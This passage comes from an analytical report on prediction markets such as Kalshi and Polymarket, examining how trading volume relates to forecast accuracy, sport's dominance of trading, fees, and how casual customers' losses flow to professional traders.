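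Bürgi and colleagues divided their contracts into five equal groups by volume. The average volume was about $1,500 in the quietest group and $281,000 in the busiest. Based on a line fitted to each group's closing prices, Yes contracts at 5 cents won about 2.8% of the time in the quietest group and 3.5% in the busiest. The busiest group had nearly 200 times the volume, but its win rate was less than 1 point closer to the 5% implied by the price, and it still had a clear favourite-longshot bias.

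Comparisons between subjects and exchanges support the same conclusion. In Le's Kalshi data, sport had almost seven times as many trades as cryptocurrency, but the two were about equally well calibrated. Polymarket had nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, yet its political prices were too close to 50 cents. A political contract priced at 70 cents had roughly a 77% chance of paying out on Polymarket and 80% on Kalshi.

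Larger trades weren't priced more accurately either. Prices in large political trades on Kalshi were even more compressed towards 50 cents than those in single-contract trades. In sport, trade size made almost no difference.

Some studies have found better forecasts where there was less trading. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes work by Clinton and Huang on more than 2,500 political markets from the 2024 campaign. PredictIt, a small exchange with tight limits on each trader, had the best record, ahead of Kalshi at 78% and the much busier Polymarket at 67%. These percentages are the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance, so they don't measure how strongly prices favored one outcome. The exchanges also listed different questions. When Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt with Kalshi on the same contests and days, PredictIt did slightly worse, scoring 0.193 against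 0.182 (lower is better) in Georgia and Wisconsin.

Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, usually a sign of poor liquidity, had better Brier scores. They think niche markets attract specialists and few casual bettors. But the niche questions may also have been easier, and Brier scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Most of these studies leave out markets with almost no trading, which is where extra money should help most. Crane and Strumpf's results for the US House of Representatives begin to fill that gap. On 31 October 2024, six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, and they attracted little interest. The table compares Kalshi with the best poll-based model for each type of contest:

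| Contest | Amount traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | Best model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| Presidency, by state and district | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The market was more accurate than the best model wherever at least $10 million was traded, and less accurate where less than $500,000 was traded. In the House districts, Kalshi's prices were barely more accurate than always predicting 50%. They were more accurate than the model of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts, and someone who bet according to that model would have made 58 cents per dollar staked.

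Crane and Strumpf think that the small sums, which averaged under $10,000 per district, gave people too little reason to correct the prices. This fits the calculation based on Kyle's model, in which extra noise traders matter most in a market that has almost none. The contracts were also new, and Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to rule out an unusually bad week.

Even if low volume did cause the poor forecasts, trading was thin in the House contracts, not across Kalshi. People bought more than $200 million of Kalshi's election contracts in the last five days of the campaign. These customers were interested in politics, had money in their accounts and could reach the House contracts in the same app, but hardly any of them traded there. If a boom in presidential betting didn't produce good prices for House races in the same election, there is little reason to assume that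 a boom in basketball betting will do so for inflation or epidemics.

The House results can't test that directly, because Kalshi didn't yet offer sports markets. They do suggest that an exchange should subsidize the thin markets themselves. Subsidies on the scale of the earlier $10,000 example would have cost Kalshi at most about $166,000 for all 24 districts.

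## What is traded, and who wins and loses

Kalshi's House contracts attracted little money in 2024, and most contracts on today's exchanges have the same problem. On Polymarket, the busiest 1% of events account for 64% of trading, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The two exchanges' customers also have different tastes. Pew Research Center calculated these shares of trading volume for July 2024 to April 2026:

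| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Economics shares the last row with weather, entertainment and mention markets, so it makes up less than a tenth of trading on either exchange. The Polymarket column covers only its international exchange, not the smaller US one, where parlays have driven much of the recent growth, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

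The table probably understates how much of Kalshi's current trading is on sport, because it includes several months before Kalshi listed any. On 11 May 2026, sport and parlays made up 83.6% of Kalshi's volume and cryptocurrency 12.3%, according to The Event Horizon's *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?*. That left about 4% for politics, economics and everything else. Trading on the two exchanges doubled between May and July, mostly because of sport, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

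Parlays have since become the largest part of Kalshi's business on busy weekends. They accounted for 61% of nearly $5 billion in trading on the first full weekend of the 2026 NFL season, according to *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026). By comparison, people traded $2.7 billion on all of that year's US elections, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

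Most of this trading is probably in contracts that settle within hours or days. An ordinary game ends the same evening, and Oddpool, a guide to the exchanges, mentions Polymarket contracts on cryptocurrency prices that last only 15 minutes. But some contracts that take years to settle are popular too. By November 2026, people had traded about $3 billion on the 2028 elections, more than on the 2026 ones. This fits poorly with Whitaker and Mazlish's theory that gamblers want quick results, although a trader can sell long before 2028. Cheap contracts on candidates with little chance of winning may also inflate the total, if Pew counted each one at its $1 payout as it did in its earlier analysis.

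### Why published shares differ

In May 2026 Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, disputed the common claim that 90% of the exchange's volume is on sport. He said the share was falling and was "something like 70%" when he last checked. The Event Horizon found that ordinary sports contracts made up 61% of volume in the 30 days to 12 May, and parlays another 26%. Heaslip's figure falls between the 61% and the combined 87%.

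Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, said in June that sport's share had been declining. The trade publication SGI Europe traced his claim to a count that put sport at 53% for the week of 8 June. That count left out parlays, which Kalshi puts in a separate category called "Exotics". With Exotics included, the share for that week was 85.2%. SGI Europe examined 100 rows of data on Exotics contracts, and every one derived from sport. Someone who bets that the Lakers and the Celtics will both win is betting on sport, so 85.2% is the better measure of sport's share.

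The other main source of confusion is how to measure the size of a trade. Most published figures count each contract at its $1 face value. A customer who pays $1 for a parlay that could win another $99 therefore adds $100 to the exchange's volume, the same amount as a customer who pays $50 for 100 contracts on the Lakers at 50 cents each.

Suppose these two customers trade on the same day as a third, who spends $50 on inflation contracts at 50 cents each. Sport's share of the day's trading could be any of these:

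| How to count | Parlay counted as sport | Parlay counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 67% | 33% |
| Money the customers staked | 50% | 50% |

The parlay barely affects a total measured by stakes, because it cost only $1. Its face value does represent real money, since the seller has to put up the other $99, but it is a poor guide to how much customers spend.

Trading volume can be far larger than the amount staked. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi had a record $3.01 billion in volume on a Saturday in September 2026, and that long-shot parlays made up 38% of it on stakes of $4.1 million. Customers were paying an average of about a third of a cent for each $1 of the parlays' face value. Without those parlays, the day's volume would have been about $1.9 billion.

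Counting trades at face value also makes exchanges look bigger relative to sportsbooks, which report the money customers stake. A $40 bet on the Lakers at 40 cents adds $40 to a sportsbook's total but $100 to Kalshi's. Pew compared the $24 billion traded on the two exchanges in April 2026 with about $14 billion a month at legal US sportsbooks, but because of this difference in counting, the figures don't show that the exchanges had overtaken sportsbooks. The research firm H2 Gambling Capital put prediction markets at about 27% of legal US sports-betting volume during the 2026 World Cup, up from 9% at the start of the year. Popper and Cresswell (2026), in *Prediction markets Swell to 27% of sports bets during World Cup*, call that comparison imprecise too, because the companies count differently.

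### What a trade costs

Kalshi's standard fee for an immediate trade, in dollars, is

0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*),

rounded up to the next cent, where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price of each one in dollars. For 100 contracts at 50 cents, this is 0.07 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $1.75. The stake is $50, so the fee is 3.5% of it. The fee in dollars is highest at 50 cents, but as a share of the stake it is always 7% × (1 − *P*), which is highest for the cheapest contracts:

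| Price | Cost of 100 contracts | Fee | Fee as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $10 | $0.63 | 6.3% |
| 30 cents | $30 | $1.47 | 4.9% |
| 50 cents | $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% |
| 70 cents | $70 | $1.47 | 2.1% |
| 90 cents | $90 | $0.63 | 0.7% |

Kalshi filed this formula with the CFTC in 2022, and it still applies to most of its markets. Exceptions include a half-price fee for contracts on two stock indices. The fees in the table match Kalshi's schedule of February 2026, according to the data site 0xinsider, and InGame (2026) describes the same pattern in a comparison it checked on 1 September. Polymarket charged almost no fees for most of its history, but in March 2026 it introduced fees that vary by subject. InGame rates Polymarket as the cheapest regulated exchange for most trade sizes.

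Rounding makes very small trades more expensive. The fee on a single 10-cent contract is 1 cent, or a tenth of the stake. A trader can pay less by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. According to InGame, in markets where Kalshi charges for such offers, the fee is a quarter of the usual one. But whoever accepts the offer may know more than the trader who posted it.

Fees are another measure of what people trade. Sport generated about 89% of Kalshi's fees in 2025, or $234.6 million out of $263.5 million, according to a Yahoo Finance estimate cited by SGI Europe. Long-shot parlays can't distort this figure much. At the standard rate, the $4.1 million staked on them that September Saturday would have produced about $290,000 in fees, or 1.6% of the day's $18.2 million. Sport's dominance therefore doesn't depend on counting contracts at face value. The estimate is approximate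 because Kalshi doesn't publish its revenue, so Yahoo Finance applied the fee formula to public trading data.

### Comparison with a sportsbook

Mansour says sportsbooks keep a margin of 15 to 20%, while Kalshi earns about 1% in fees. These percentages aren't comparable, because a sportsbook's margin is a share of what its customers stake, and Kalshi's 1% makes sense only as a share of a contract's face value. Le applied Kalshi's fee formula to actual trades and found an average fee of 1.33 cents per $1 contract in sport. On an evenly matched game, the fee is 3.5% of the stake.

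Mansour's figure for sportsbooks is also too high for an ordinary single bet. On an evenly matched game, US sportsbooks commonly ask customers to risk $110 to win $100. Someone who wins half of these bets loses an average of $5 per bet, or 4.5% of the stake. Kalshi's 3.5% is lower, but the customer may also have to pay a market maker slightly more than the contract is worth. If she pays 51 cents for a contract worth 50, she loses an average of 5.4% of her stake including the fee, more than at the sportsbook.

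The sportsbook's margin compounds in a parlay. If the sportsbook multiplies its usual odds for evenly matched games, a customer loses an average of 9% of the stake on a parlay of two games, 17% on four and 31% on eight. Mansour's figure of 15 to 20% is therefore reasonable for a typical parlay, but not for a single bet.

Kalshi's parlays are probably cheaper than the sportsbook's, even though many are bad value. Moshrefi found that parlays on eight games cost 7% more than the prices of the separate contracts implied. Adding the standard fee brings the average loss to about 13% of the stake, less than half the sportsbook's 31%. For ten games, the average loss is about 25% on Kalshi and 37% at the sportsbook. But the lower price doesn't help a customer who responds by buying more parlays or choosing longer ones. During 12 hours on 16 June 2026, half of Kalshi's parlay trades combined more than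 three outcomes and about a fifth more than six, according to data in *LOPMM* (2026).

Records of customers' losses are less favourable to the exchanges. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of their stake, compared with 5% at sportsbooks. Futurism reports an analyst's finding that the worst-off quarter of users lost about 28 cents per dollar on prediction markets and 11 cents in traditional betting.

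One likely reason is that exchanges let skilled traders keep winning. A sportsbook that limits its most successful customers does so to protect its own profits, but the limits also keep ordinary customers from funding those winnings. The comparison could also reflect differences between the customers. People who choose long shots, for example, would pay higher fees relative to their stakes and lose more to the favourite-longshot bias, wherever they bet.

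### New York City's account holders

Kalshi's figures for New York City, which Gouker quotes from the city council's press release of 24 November 2026, show losses by age from 1 January to 1 November:

| Age | Accounts | Net loss | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 51,000 | $8.9 million | $175 |
| 21 and over | 433,000 | $43.6 million | $101 |
| All individuals | 484,000 | $52.5 million | $108 |

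Customers aged 18 to 20 held 10.5% of the accounts and traded only about 4% of the contracts, but suffered about 17% of the losses. That works out to a loss of about 2.3 cents per contract, compared with 0.5 cents for everyone older. The comparison is rough because the council's trading averages start two months before its loss figures. It also doesn't prove that young people make worse choices, since a few older professionals who trade huge numbers of contracts at a small profit could pull down their group's average loss per contract.

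The average loss of $108 is across all registered accounts, including those that never traded. Mansour says that 80% of Kalshi's users never trade. If the same is true of these New York accounts, about 97,000 of them traded and lost an average of about $540 each.

The winners' gains also lower the average loss, because the council reported net losses. Kalshi says it has 2.9 losing users for every winning one. At that ratio, about 72,000 of the 97,000 accounts would have lost money. Their average loss would be at least $730, and higher once the winners' gains are added back.

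Some accounts could still have lost far more than that average. If just 1% of the 484,000 accounts had lost nearly $11,000 each and the rest had broken even, the overall average would still be $108. To identify people in trouble, the council would need the distribution of losses and, ideally, what each person could afford to lose.

The quoted parts of the press release don't include the gains of the city's institutional accounts, but Gouker reproduces a post in which Brad Allen puts them at $340 million. Allen also says that Mansour boasted in August that New Yorkers had won $200 million on Kalshi. That can be true only if the total includes the winnings of New York's trading firms.

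The New York firms trade against customers across the country. Individual New Yorkers lost $52.5 million, less than a sixth of the firms' reported gains, so most of those gains came from elsewhere. The figures therefore don't measure how much money went from individual New Yorkers to local firms, but they fit a national pattern in which professionals profit at the expense of casual customers.

### Casual traders and professionals

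Polymarket records its trades publicly, so researchers can follow each account. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) tracked 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026:

| Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Lost more than $1,000 | 9% |
| Lost $100 to $1,000 | 15% |
| Lost less than $100 | 32% |
| Made less than $100 | 26% |
| Made $100 to $1,000 | 11% |
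| Made more than $1,000 | 7% |

The median account lost less than $2, but about one in eleven lost more than $1,000 in six weeks. Among people who made at least 1,000 trades, a third lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much, so trading constantly was not a sign of being a professional.

Pew drew its sample from recent trades on ten busy events, which would have picked up frequent traders more often than occasional ones. The share of all Polymarket users with large losses may therefore be lower than in the sample. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and that several people may share one.

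People who mainly bet on sport traded more often than others. They made a median of 69 trades over the six weeks, compared with 13 for those who mainly traded on politics. Some of that gap may be seasonal, because the period included the basketball finals and the start of the World Cup.

Pew also found that the median user placed about three-quarters of their trades on one subject, and 24% of users traded on only one. This counts against the cross-subsidy claim. Users seem to make some trades outside their main subject, but Pew doesn't show how many of those are on consequential questions.

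Over longer periods, most Polymarket users lose money and a few make a lot. JBizNews' *0.1% Of Polymarket Accounts Take Home 67% Of All Profits, Investigation Finds* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million accounts going back to November 2022. More than 70% lost money, and the typical user was down between $1 and $100. The top 0.1% took 67% of all profits, nearly $500 million.

The losses were concentrated too. The worst-off tenth of accounts had lost an average of $4,000 each, or about $640 million in total. A small minority of customers therefore provided most of the money that the biggest winners took, while most losing customers contributed very little.

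In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of profits. Others sometimes describe this group as the top 1% of all users, which would be larger. Some figures also differ between accounts of the research. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), three of the researchers say that about 40% of users made a profit and that the top 0.1% took roughly half of all gains.

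Such concentrated profits don't prove that the winners are skilled. Suppose 100 people bet on coin tosses, 99 staking $10 each and one staking $10,000. If the big bettor wins along with about half of the others, he takes about 95% of the winnings through luck alone. Trading on Polymarket is almost this unequal, since 1% of accounts account for 79% of trading. Akey and colleagues found that users who did well in one month tended to do slightly better in the next, but they warn that this may result from which users stayed in the data.

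How people trade is better evidence of skill. Successful users tended to post offers and wait, as market makers do, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available. Qin and Yang report that 1% of the accounts that post offers on Polymarket handle 84% of that side of the trading. Akey and colleagues also examined the most successful accounts and concluded that inside information was unlikely to explain their profits.

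Kalshi's records show a similar flow of money. The American Prospect describes a study in which traders who accepted offers, known as takers, lost an average of 1.12% per trade, while those who posted the offers gained as much. In Kalshi's early days, before professional market makers arrived, takers came out ahead. Ordinary customers started to lose around the time the professionals arrived, which suggests that the professionals did more than make trading convenient.

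A lawyer suing Kalshi argues that its customers are betting against the house, as they would in a casino. Kalshi's spokeswoman told NPR that a house "has monopoly pricing power", whereas market makers compete with one another (Michigan Public, 2026). That difference is real, but market makers can still win as a group.

The most detailed estimate of Kalshi's takers' losses comes from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. It analysed more than 400 million trades from Kalshi's launch in 2021 to May 2026:

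| Category | Trades | Takers' estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 280 million | $371.6 million |
| Exotics, including most parlays | 18 million | over $100 million |
| All categories | over 400 million | $583.5 million |

Exotics made up less than 5% of the trades but at least 17% of the losses. Takers lost about $1.30 per sports trade and more than $5 per exotic one. The Roosevelt Institute treats takers as ordinary customers, but some takers are professionals who accept offers when they see a bad price, and some ordinary customers post offers themselves. If those professionals made money, ordinary takers lost more than $583.5 million.

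Outsiders will struggle to update this estimate because Dune, which published Kalshi's detailed trading results, closed free access to them on 15 May 2026 and later offered the data for $40,000. Two days before the closure, the news site Sportico had used the data to report that retail customers lost $117 million on parlays in the first four months of the year. Dune denies any connection between the report and the closure.

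Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf records that follow each customer in its 2024 election markets. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, they report that the 0.2% of users who traded most accounted for 78.7% of the volume and earned a return of 1.5%. Users who made 2 to 100 trades lost about 9.5%, and those who traded only once lost 55.9%.

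The last figure depends heavily on one election, so it is weak evidence that beginners are terrible forecasters. One-time traders put 73% of their money on Harris. If her contracts had cost 40 cents and Trump's 60, someone who split their money in those proportions would have lost 55% when Trump won, but would have made 82% if Harris had won. The heavy traders' small profit on a huge volume is more convincing, because they could have earned it without a large one-sided bet.

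### What losses can and can't show about motive

These records support Hanson's idea that casual traders' losses pay better-equipped traders to correct prices. They also show that most of this money rewarded knowledge of games. Of the $583.5 million that takers lost on Kalshi, at most about $112 million was outside sport and exotics, and some of that was on cryptocurrency and mention markets.

It is much harder to infer why people trade from the fact that they lose. Contracts for difference let people bet on the price of a share or currency without owning it. In Europe, between 62% and 82% of retail accounts at brokers offering these contracts also lose money, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket’s Loss Statistics Hide a Different Reality*. Many people lose money trading ordinary shares too. Some of them want excitement and others believe they have found a bargain, and the same could be true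 of people who lose money trading on sports.

Stocks tend to grow in value over time, while event contracts are zero-sum even before fees. However, a customer may not know this.

A loss doesn't rule out hedging either, since even the Manhattan bar could expect to lose a little on its Knicks contracts. To identify a hedge, researchers would need to know what else the trader stood to gain or lose, which an exchange's trading records don't include.

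The contracts people choose are better evidence of why they trade. A business might want protection against the Lakers winning a title, but it would rarely need a contract that pays only if the Lakers win, their star scores more than 20 points and two other teams also win. Parlays like this make more sense as a cheap chance at a large prize. Their growth is fairly good evidence that many of Kalshi's customers want entertainment or a big win, though it can't show what any particular customer wants.

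More institutional trading doesn't necessarily mean more hedging, because institutions include trading firms that sell parlays to football fans. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose by 4,124% in six months, according to Chernikova (2026) in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*. Hedge funds are testing trading models there and brokers are arranging some real hedges, but an economist she cites thinks parlays account for most of the growth.

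## Exchanges with and without sports

If sports betting supports useful forecasts, exchanges that offer it should have more markets on serious subjects than exchanges that don't, or those markets should be busier or better. Sports betting might pay for software, attract market makers or bring in customers who later bet on other subjects. Both kinds of exchange have existed for decades, so comparing their histories is a rough test of the cross-subsidy claim.

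### Politics and play money

The Iowa Electronic Markets listed mostly elections, plus a few other subjects such as Federal Reserve policy. The university ran them for teaching and research and charged no trading fees, so they didn't have to earn a profit. In 2008 Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz, who all helped run the markets, compared their prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Iowa researchers also opened a market on influenza and gave health workers grant money to trade with. Forecasts can be especially valuable for epidemics, and in this case a research grant supplied the money that, according to the cross-subsidy claim, comes from gamblers.

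Iowa stayed small because the CFTC tolerated it only as an academic project with tight limits. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, opened PredictIt in 2014 on similar terms. It listed almost only political contracts, and each contract was limited to 5,000 traders with at most $850 each. PredictIt funded itself by taking 10% of traders' profits and 5% of withdrawals. These fees left obvious errors in the prices. In races with many candidates, for example, the Yes prices often added up to well over $1, because traders would have paid more in fees than they earned by correcting them. Even so, PredictIt's forecasting record in 2024 was broadly comparable to those of much bigger exchanges.

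The CFTC tried to close PredictIt in 2022, but an appeals court kept it open. In 2025 the regulator raised the limit on what each trader could invest in a contract to $3,500 and approved PredictIt to run a full exchange. Legal restrictions had kept PredictIt small more than a lack of sports bettors had.

Manifold, which started in 2021, uses play money and lets anyone write a question. Grants, investors and sales of play money have funded it. In the summer of 2023, one of its busiest markets was on whether LK-99, a material announced by Korean researchers, was a room-temperature superconductor. A scientific question can evidently attract many users without sport or real money, at least when the news is exciting. In 2024 Manifold tried a sweepstakes, a legal format that let users win cash, but it returned to play money alone in 2025, apparently because the sweepstakes attracted too few people.

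### Exchanges that began with sport

TradeSports, the Irish exchange whose football prices in 2003 were about as accurate as play-money ones, made its money mainly from sport. In the same year, it took over Intrade, a site for politics and current events. TradeSports already had customers and a working exchange, which helped Intrade. American journalists quoted Intrade's prices widely during the 2008 and 2012 elections.

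Sport may have helped Intrade get started, but the political site outlived the sports one by more than four years. A 2006 US law made it hard for online gambling companies to take payments from Americans, and TradeSports closed in 2008. In November 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade for offering Americans contracts on subjects such as the price of gold and economic statistics, which were more useful than contracts on sport. Intrade then shut out its US customers. It closed in March 2013, after auditors had questioned payments to its late founder.

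Betfair provides a longer test, having opened in Britain in 2000 with far more legal freedom than any US exchange had at the time. It takes a commission on winnings and grew mainly through betting on horse racing and football, with politics a smaller part of the business. Major elections still attract large sums. Customers bet more than £100 million on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Remain lost, although prices on the evening of the vote implied a better than 80% chance that it would win.

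Betfair is the best historical evidence for a modest version of the claim, which is that a sports exchange can cheaply host a busy market on a famous election. But after 26 years, it hasn't become a well-known source of forecasts on inflation, epidemics or science. These subjects don't seem to become popular just because an exchange has plenty of sports customers.

### Kalshi's first months with sport

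Kalshi offers a more direct comparison because it ran for more than three years without sport before adding it. Investors funded it at first, including with $30 million in February 2021, according to SGI Europe. Its trading volume rose 980% in 2024 to $1.97 billion, according to Sacra's *$24M/year FanDuel for prediction markets*, which implies about $180 million in 2023. The presidential election produced most of the growth. Pew Research Center found that politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume in October and November 2024.

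Some of the useful markets were already accurate. Diercks and colleagues, quoted in The Defiant's *Fed Research Finds Kalshi Markets Outperform Wall Street Surveys*, report that on the day of every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, Kalshi's traders considered the correct interest rate the most likely.

O'Boyle (2025), in *Kalshi More Reliant On Sports Than DraftKings Or FanDuel, Data Shows*, analysed every trade on Kalshi from 25 February to 17 May 2025, except those on one missing day. Sport made up around a tenth of volume for the first 21 days. Its share was 75% from 18 March, Kalshi's first full day of contracts on individual college basketball games, and 70% over the whole period.

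Those three percentages are enough to estimate how much other trading changed. For sport to average 70% overall, the 60 days after the change must have had about 12 times the volume of the 21 days before it. Total volume was a little over $1 billion, which gives these rough daily averages:

| | Before 18 March | From 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | $0.4 million | $11.5 million |
| Everything else | $3.3 million | $3.8 million |

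Sports trading rose about thirtyfold and other trading by about 17%. Because O'Boyle's percentages are rounded, the increase in other trading could be between zero and about 40%. The second period also included a Canadian election and the choice of a new pope, which would have attracted traders even without sports markets.

Sport was 39% of Kalshi's $68 million volume in the week of the February 2025 Super Bowl, according to SGI Europe, which leaves about $41 million for everything else. Non-sports trading was $35.2 million in a week in May 2025, according to The Cryptonomist's *Kalshi non-sports volume tops $1B weekly for the first time* (2026). The arrival of sports bettors therefore had little visible effect on other markets within the first few months, though it could have had a slower effect.

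### Growth outside sport since then

Non-sports trading did grow a great deal later. The table shows approximate monthly averages:

| Period | All trading on Kalshi | Outside sport |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2024 | $164 million | $164 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $250 million |
| April 2026 | $15 billion | $2 billion |

The 2025 figures come from *Prediction Markets Have Big US Ambitions* (2026), which reports a total of $24 billion, with a little over $3 billion outside sport. The last row combines Pew's figure for April's volume with The Event Horizon's finding that sport and parlays made up 87% of trading in the 30 days to 12 May.

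The Cryptonomist reports even faster growth in non-sports trading, from $35.2 million to $1 billion a week in the year to May 2026, but the $1 billion probably includes sports parlays. The April estimate in the table is roughly $450 million a week, which would still be a thirteenfold rise.

Much of the trading outside sport was in cryptocurrency. If the shares recorded on 11 May were typical, the remaining categories, including politics and economics, came to about $600 million a month. That is a small part of Kalshi's business, but it is 40 times the exchange's entire monthly volume in 2023. Critics who cite only sport's share of trading miss this growth. Someone who wants to trade on inflation benefits from a busier inflation market even if football trading grows faster.

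Sports produced about 89% of Kalshi's fees in 2025, and InGame found that elections and Federal Reserve decisions produced most of the rest. The non-sports fees, about $29 million, exceeded Kalshi's total revenue in 2024, which Sacra estimates at $24 million.

Investors also became more interested in Kalshi after it began offering sports markets. SGI Europe lists four funding rounds between June 2025 and May 2026, totaling almost $2.5 billion. These figures don't show how much of the money Kalshi spends on economics or science markets.

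### Economics, science and Congress

Combined monthly trading on economics at Kalshi and Polymarket grew by 905% in 2025, to $112 million, according to DeFi Rate's *New Report*. Technology and science grew by 1,637%, to $123 million, and politics by 43%, to $1.2 billion. The two largest increases were from small bases, since economics must have had about $11 million a month a year earlier, and technology and science about $7 million.

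The growth in congressional elections is easier to interpret, because the same kind of contest comes round every two years. Radde gives these totals for the two exchanges, with the 2024 count starting in July of that year:

| Contest | 2024 cycle | 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | $379 million | $1.87 billion |
| Governors | $4 million | $638 million |
| Presidency | $7.96 billion | None |

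Kalshi's midterm trading had passed $1.4 billion by election day (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*). Its congressional contracts drew only about $11 million in Crane and Strumpf's 2024 data, but a court had let Kalshi list them barely a month before that vote. A full election season would have increased trading with or without sport. The rise for governors also partly reflects the number of races, since 36 states elected a governor in 2026 and only 11 did in 2024.

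The number of markets grew much faster than the amount traded. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted more than 21,000 congressional markets by mid-October 2026, compared with 463 in the whole 2024 cycle (Zilber, 2026, *Bettors wager over $220M on midterm election outcomes on Kalshi, Polymarket*). Trading rose from $92 million to $220 million, so the average per market fell from about $199,000 to about $10,000. These totals are lower than Radde's, partly because the 2026 count stops three weeks before the vote.

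The average exaggerates the decline, because 58% of the new markets were on margins of victory, and many of the narrower ones had few traders. Only 16% were on who would win, but those attracted the vast majority of the money. Even if they had attracted all of it, they would have averaged about $65,000 each. Sports revenue may have made it cheap to list thousands of extra questions, but that didn't bring traders to them.

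*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 20,330 science markets on Polymarket, along with 46,883 on politics and 357,359 on sport, but finds that science trading there has also stayed relatively low. On Kalshi, however, political markets have drawn more trading on average than sports markets. Up to the end of 2025, Le counts 6,609 political markets, which averaged about 330,000 contracts each, and 55,637 sports markets, which averaged about 230,000.

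A business that wants to hedge needs liquidity, which remains modest in markets on economics. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) covers Kalshi's contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate from January 2023 to March 2026. Traders exchanged $9,326 on the median day and more than $651,000 on the busiest days. Most trading took place around the Fed's meetings.

By comparison, *From Betting to Trading* (Doshi, 2026) measured the offers waiting at the best prices on college basketball games in March 2026. Before a game, they peaked at about 73,000 contracts, worth roughly $18,000 on each side. One bettor could therefore bet more on a single game without moving the price than everyone together bet on the Fed's decision on a typical day. The Fed figure covers years with and without sports markets, so it can't show whether liquidity improved when sports bettors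 arrived.

The serious markets look stronger when measured by open interest, the number of contracts outstanding at a given moment. Four Pillars puts sport at about 46% of Kalshi's open interest and cryptocurrency at 2%, leaving about half for everything else. Contracts on the next president stay in that total for years, while those on a basketball game drop out the same night. The non-sports share shows that people are willing to leave money in long-lasting contracts, but a trader can't necessarily buy or sell one quickly at a good price.

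### Robinhood's non-sports contracts

Robinhood, an app best known for trading shares, also sells event contracts and sends the orders to exchanges. Its finance chief, Shiv Verma, said that contracts on subjects other than sport rose from 15% of this trading in the second quarter of 2026 to about 30% in the third, according to Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*. Robinhood's total was 13 billion contracts in the second quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported, and 16.4 billion in the third. In contracts, the shares work out as:

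| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 11.1 billion | 11.5 billion |
| Everything else | 1.9 billion | 4.9 billion |

Non-sports contracts gained share in the third quarter because trading in them grew about two and a half times, while sports trading rose slightly from the second quarter. Sport's share rises during a big tournament and falls afterwards, but the end of the football World Cup on 19 July doesn't seem to explain the change. Although June was Robinhood's busiest month, a lot of World Cup betting took place in the third quarter. On Kalshi, the tournament's volume rose from $6.67 billion on 22 June to $24.2 billion on 14 July, according to figures the company gave Fortune (2026).

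After the World Cup, fans with less to bet on in August may also have tried other subjects, as the cross-subsidy claim predicts. Robinhood's totals don't separate those fans from investors who had never bet on a game.

The midterms probably explain only a small part of the rise in non-sports trading on Robinhood, which was about 3 billion contracts. Radde's total for all the 2026 elections on Kalshi and Polymarket was only $2.7 billion, or 2.7 billion contracts at $1 each. Much of that trading came after the third quarter ended. On Polymarket, daily trading on US elections rose 6.6-fold in the 30 days to 2 November, according to TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026). Radde's total leaves out Rothera, an exchange that Robinhood partly owns, but Rothera would have needed an enormous election business to change this conclusion.

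That makes cryptocurrency the most likely main cause. Robinhood's customers already trade it in the same app, and cryptocurrency's share of Kalshi's volume was rising in the spring. In the remarks Gouker reports, Verma didn't break the 30% down by subject or explain how Robinhood classifies parlays. If Robinhood put some sports parlays in a separate category, as Kalshi does, the start of the American football season would have inflated the non-sports share. A switch from trading on football to trading on the price of bitcoin over the next 15 minutes would also do little to produce useful forecasts.

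### Whether sports bettors move to other subjects

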